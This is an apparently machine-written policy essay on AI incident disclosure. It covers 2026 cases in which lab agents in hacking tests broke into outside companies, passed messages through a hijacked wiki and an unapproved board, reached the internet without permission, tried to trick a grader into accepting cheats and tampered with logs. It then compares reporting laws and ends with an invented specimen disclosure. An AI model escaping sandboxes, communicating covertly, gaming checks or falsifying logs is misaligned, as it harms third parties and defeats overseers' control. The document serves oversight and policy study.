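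But there is also evidence that behaviour got worse. OpenAI applied its newer monitors to old records from a training run that contributed to the main Hugging Face model. Unauthorized communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both became more common as the run went on. Better detection cannot explain the increase, because OpenAI searched the whole run afterwards. This evidence comes from one run at one company, though, and Anthropic's newest model behaved better than its older ones in the July incidents. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that weak internal controls and unexpectedly fast progress in the models were both to blame.

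AI intrusions are easier to miss than robot deaths, so they can't reliably show whether detection or danger has increased. Two of the victims in Anthropic's incidents did not know anyone had broken in, and Hugging Face noticed an intruder but did not at first know whose it was.

Anthropic's first search at least gives a number to divide by. Six of the 141,006 runs it examined led to an intrusion:

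6 / 141,006 = about 4 per 100,000 runs

Four of the six affected the same company in the same test, so the figure is rough and applies to one set of tests, not to AI agents in general. To compare it with a later figure, researchers would need to search similar tests with similar tools.

It is too early to conclude that the new safeguards worked, even though none of the dated incidents in the table happened after July. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January intrusion, and at that pace an intrusion from September 2026 would not be found until the spring of 2027.

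## What AI laboratories must disclose, and what accident records suggest they should

The public learned of the 2026 intrusions because laboratories chose to disclose them, or because journalists and outside researchers uncovered them. Reporting laws played a smaller part. They mostly require reports only in cases of serious harm, and those reports go to officials rather than to the public or other laboratories.

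### The reporting laws

The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One covers *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), the company that provides such a system must report a serious incident to the authorities in the country where it happened. The company must report as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused the incident, and within 15 days of learning about it. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the limit is ten days for a death and two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

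In July 2026 the EU postponed most of its rules on high-risk AI systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by existing product laws (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Lawyers describe the effect on Article 73, which covers incident reporting, differently. Pinsent Masons, writing about the provisional deal, listed incident reporting among the postponed rules. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* ties the delay to three sections of the act that do not include Article 73. The difference may matter little in practice, because the postponed sections contain the rules that decide which systems are high-risk.

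The other European duty matters more to AI laboratories. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says their providers must report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets more specific deadlines, including five days for a cybersecurity breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI has signed the code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

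The United States had no federal AI safety statute as of late August 2026, so the main duties come from the states. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
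2. A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

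The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses the same definition in the state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also adopted the definition.

| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | How fast | What others see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems a company builds on its own general-purpose model | 2, 10 or 15 days | No general duty to publish |
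| EU, most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; five days for a cybersecurity breach under the code | No general duty to publish |
| California | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A yearly anonymized summary from 2027 |
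| New York | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A yearly anonymized summary from 2028 |

Both states exempt the reports from public records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), even California's legislature and governor may receive redacted versions. Both laws require a company to give only the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A company could comply without mentioning a cause, an earlier warning or a remedy.

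California's penalties are modest. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, but only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue count as large, so one fine is less than 0.2% of revenue. New York can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations.

### Was the Hugging Face intrusion reportable?

OpenAI learned by 20 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to report serious incidents, did not apply because a model in an internal hacking test is not a high-risk system on the European market.

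Whether Article 55 applies is less clear, partly because its duties attach to models that a company has "placed on the market". The AI Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that this leaves a gap for unreleased models. OpenAI described the model that drove the intrusion as a research model it had not intended to release. But *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models a company keeps in-house may still fall under the act. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the intrusion, so if OpenAI had already released it in Europe, the exclusion would not cover the whole incident.

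To be reportable, the incident must also have been serious. The agents copied private code, but nobody was hurt and the financial loss seems to have been limited. Still, the five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches suggests that an intrusion can be serious enough. Under that deadline, a report would have been due by 25 July. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. It adds that OpenAI told the AI Office about this incident.

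The EU AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. These requests have more force than an appeal for voluntary disclosure because a company that gives the AI Office incomplete information can be fined.

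In California, only the fourth category could apply, since the other three require death, injury or catastrophe. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that category in July, before OpenAI and its outside reviewers had published their full reports. They thought it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI, but the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Later evidence makes deception easier to establish. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents spent days trying to trick the test's scoring system into accepting cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

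The exception for tests probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a sandbox, not to find out whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

The hardest requirement to meet is "materially increased catastrophic risk". California's list of relevant conduct includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and the agents did both. But the intrusion must also show that harm to more than 50 people, or damage above $1 billion, had become materially more likely. It arguably did, since agents that break into a software company unprompted could also break into a hospital. Arnold and Llerena thought the link to harm on that scale was weak. Jonathan Snow, a state official, told a hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. That was 16 days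 before OpenAI's technical report, so the state may have known less about the deception than the public does now. If the law had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion by 4 August.

New York's law was not yet in force. If it had been, it would have raised the same questions, with a report due by 23 July, provided that OpenAI developed, deployed or operated the model at least partly in New York.

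### Would anyone have had to report the May warning?

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using an unapproved message board and reaching the internet without permission. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* reports that OpenAI's teams failed to raise the alarm. The laws would probably not have required them to tell anyone outside the company.

| Law | July intrusion | May warning | Words that decide it |
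|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | No | No | "High-risk"; "placed on the Union market" |
| EU, general-purpose models | Probably, but disputed | Probably not | "Placed on the market"; "serious" |
| California | No, according to the state; arguably yes | Almost certainly not | "Deceptive techniques"; "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| New York, if in force | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |

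The May events had not caused any known harm, which the European definition and three of California's categories require. The agents got around a control, but leaving notes in a shared service is not obviously deceptive. It would also have been hard to argue in May that the notes showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

If California had required a report within 15 days whenever an agent reached the internet without permission, OpenAI's report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the intrusion. State officials might not have understood its importance. But to write it, somebody at OpenAI would have had to find out what the message board was for, which the people handling the emergency in July still did not know. Arnold and Llerena similarly object that, under current laws, a company must often investigate an incident before it can tell whether the incident is reportable, although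 reporting is supposed to produce that information.

The deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one happened, so a company that monitors its models less will have fewer incidents to report. Anthropic found its January intrusion in August, and even a 72-hour rule would have let the intrusion go unreported for those seven months.

Outsiders can sometimes fill this gap. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used about 18,000 posts to pass messages between themselves. The Next Web reports that outside researchers discovered this, rather than OpenAI or the AI Office, and that OpenAI's leaders then knew for weeks before saying anything publicly. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it received it. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed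 no formal report in another case, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

OpenAI has since asked California for a stricter law that would cover models during training and testing. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, also from The Next Web, presents this as a reversal because OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before the state passed it.

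### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

The procedure that OpenAI introduced in September 2026 covers some incidents that the laws miss. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then review it. According to Fried and Sabin, OpenAI sorts cases into three groups:

- cases ready for disclosure, which it aims to publish within six business days;
- cases that need a minor investigation, within 12 business days;
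- cases that need a larger investigation, which take longer.

OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, and it says it prefers to disclose when an incident's importance is uncertain. Employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leaders. These are good features, especially the appeal, because OpenAI staff saw both early warnings and the company let the behaviour continue.

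However, the slowest group is mainly for complex cases that involve other organizations. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably belong there, as would the cases Axios reports in which agents reached a customer of the computing company Modal Labs and a user of another service. The people with the most reason to want answers quickly may therefore wait longest for public disclosure. Security and legal obligations can also delay the details in any group, and OpenAI can change the procedure at any time.

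### Public databases and their effect

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and its editors review it before publication. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the database in May 2024, when it held 657 incidents. Four named people had submitted about half of them, and the most common sources were American and British news outlets. Reporting was voluntary, and people gained nothing from doing it. Agarwal and Nene also found that the database had too little detail to identify causes or judge severity.

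The OECD's monitor finds incidents through reputable news media, so few of the 2026 intrusions would have appeared there before a laboratory disclosed them. The AI Incident Database has an entry for the Hugging Face intrusion, with 12 linked reports. It is useful as an index, but such a database can keep an early explanation that police later rejected, as in the entry on the first Goseong robot death.

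Research gives little reason to think that these records change much by themselves. Sidhu and colleagues, citing Turri and Dzombak (2023), write that collecting information about AI incidents does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk. Richards and colleagues (2025) used the AI Incident Database to study who took responsibility after AI caused harm. They found that an identifiable culprit did not necessarily lead to more accountability, and that the response depended heavily on who had built the system and who was harmed. Neither study tests whether companies that read about an incident became safer than companies that did not. That would require a comparison like the one between inspected and uninspected workplaces in California.

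### What a useful disclosure contains

Nobody has tested whether better disclosures reduce AI incidents, so the case for the following choices rests on the experience of other industries and on what went wrong in 2026.

Laboratories should disclose near misses and precursors, because organizations tend to overlook them. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines learned from near misses with obvious signs of danger but not from those that looked harmless, as the May message board also did. Later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin suggests that wording matters too, because people become more careful when they see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened. Laboratories should therefore explain both what the agents did and what they could have done next.

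A disclosure should also describe the accident pattern in enough detail for people elsewhere to recognize it. The Shizuoka Labour Bureau's single sentence about the Hamamatsu robot death was too short for that. Arnold and Llerena list the equivalent questions for AI, including how secure the sandbox was, what the agents were rewarded for, how the models differed from public versions, and whether anybody had seen similar behaviour before. If several causes combined, the laboratory should name them all. Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines, mainly the smaller and more specialized ones, had fewer later accidents when the causes of their past accidents were more varied. A report that gives only one cause would hide that variety.

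Each corrective action needs a person responsible, a date and a later report on whether it happened. At Wikimedia, many of the actions proposed after incidents were never linked to a task or code change. OpenAI's technical report listed unfinished work under "Changes made". A follow-up date would have made it easier to tell what OpenAI had done and what it still planned to do.

Laboratories should report incident counts with a measure of exposure, such as the number of test runs. Suresh and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall in Ohio's robot injuries came from safer work, because they lacked reliable employee numbers. Anthropic did better when it reported how many test runs it had examined. Laboratories should also report what share of all their runs they searched, so that readers can judge whether a low count might come from searching too few.

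Publication alone may not warn the right people quickly enough. In 1974, an airline warned only its own pilots about the misunderstanding that led to the TWA crash near Washington six weeks later. AI laboratories share contractors as well as methods, and at least three of them had intrusions during tests built or run by the contractor Irregular. If one laboratory finds a fault in a shared test, it should tell the contractor and the other customers at once, before it has worked out the full cause.

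Neither California's law nor New York's requires this. California's law also gives contractor companies that test models no protection against retaliation if they report a problem they find, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

Finally, an independent investigator should examine the most serious cases. Dahlin and Baum found that railroads relied on outside bodies to learn from one another's accidents. In the Hugging Face case, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and called the exercise an excellent precedent. METR (2026) noted gaps in the data it first received, and OpenAI later filled them. But OpenAI chose which dates the data covered, and it left out May and June. An independent investigator should be able to follow the evidence back to the first warning.

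### The case against disclosing so much

The most serious objection is that a detailed report can help attackers. If a laboratory explains how its agents escaped from a sandbox, others may use the same flaw before the developer fixes it. California's legislature gave a similar reason for keeping reports confidential, saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. This justifies withholding technical details for a limited time, but not the fact that an incident happened or its general pattern. A statement such as "agents used a shared software service to reach the internet" warns other laboratories without giving anyone working instructions.

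Disclosure can also bring lawsuits and penalties. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts this will always hold. Lawmakers could go further and stop courts from using a prompt report as evidence of fault, but they should be careful about forgiving the conduct itself. NASA's aviation reporting system protects individual pilots who make accidental mistakes. An AI laboratory is a company that can fix its own systems, and a promise of no penalties would remove one reason to do so.

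Engineers may be less candid and write less down if they know that a regulator or a rival will read their notes. A company that volunteers information can also look worse than one that stays quiet, as Google did until September. Requiring every large laboratory to disclose a minimum would reduce the advantage of staying quiet, but it would not make people write frank notes. For that, staff need a confidential way to report to somebody outside their own management, as pilots have.

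Laboratories could also send regulators more reports than they can investigate. English hospitals sent millions of reports to a national system that rarely investigated them, and AI agents can produce far more events than hospital staff can. In the Hugging Face case alone, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. A regulator would learn little from receiving each one separately, so laboratories should report each pattern once, with a count, and update the count if it recurs. Arnold and Llerena also suggest regular reports for less urgent events, with rapid notice only for the most severe. NASA's analysts show that screening can work by picking out the few aviation reports that need an alert.

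A common compromise is to let companies report in confidence and have the authority publish summaries. This works well in aviation, where thousands of people report similar problems and it is hard to guess who sent what. It will work less well for AI, which has only a few leading laboratories, because readers may recognize which one had an unusual incident even if the summary doesn't name it. To avoid this, officials may publish only totals, which would hide the accident pattern and leave other laboratories with nothing to act on.

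California's first summary will be an early test. A better arrangement would be a full confidential report to an authority with technical staff, followed within weeks by a short public account of each pattern. The public account should name the laboratory when outsiders were harmed, so they know whom to ask for help or compensation. For near misses, the pattern matters more than the name, and offering anonymity may be justified if it leads laboratories to report more of them.

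### A specimen disclosure

The laboratory and events below are invented. The disclosure covers a near miss, which none of the laws above would clearly require anyone to report.

> **Agents reached the internet during a closed test**
>
> On 3 March, 13 of our AI agents used an internal software service to reach the internet during a hacking test. We had told them not to. An engineer noticed on 9 March and stopped the test. The agents downloaded public files, and we have found no sign that they entered anyone else's systems. They could have tried to, because nothing was blocking them.
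>
> The agents were stuck on tasks they could not solve. One found that the service accepted requests from inside the sandbox and left a note telling the others. Nobody was monitoring the service. On 11 February a monitor had flagged one agent for doing the same thing, and a reviewer dismissed the alert as a false alarm.
>
> We searched all 70,000 runs of this test since 1 January. Fourteen involved unauthorized internet access, or 20 per 100,000 runs. We have not yet searched our other tests.
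>
> | Action | Person responsible | Status |
> |---|---|---|
> | Block the service from the internet | Head of network security | Done on 9 March |
> | Search our other tests for the same behaviour | Head of monitoring | Due 30 March |
> | Require two people to dismiss an alert of this kind | Head of incident response | Due 15 April |
>
> On 10 March we told the contractor that built the test and the other laboratories that use it. An outside investigator has access to all our records since 1 January, can ask for older ones, and will publish a report by 1 May without our approval.
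>
> We are withholding the name of the software until its developer fixes the flaw, or until 8 June at the latest. On 15 June we will report whether we finished each action and whether the behaviour has happened again.
>
> *Published 16 March*
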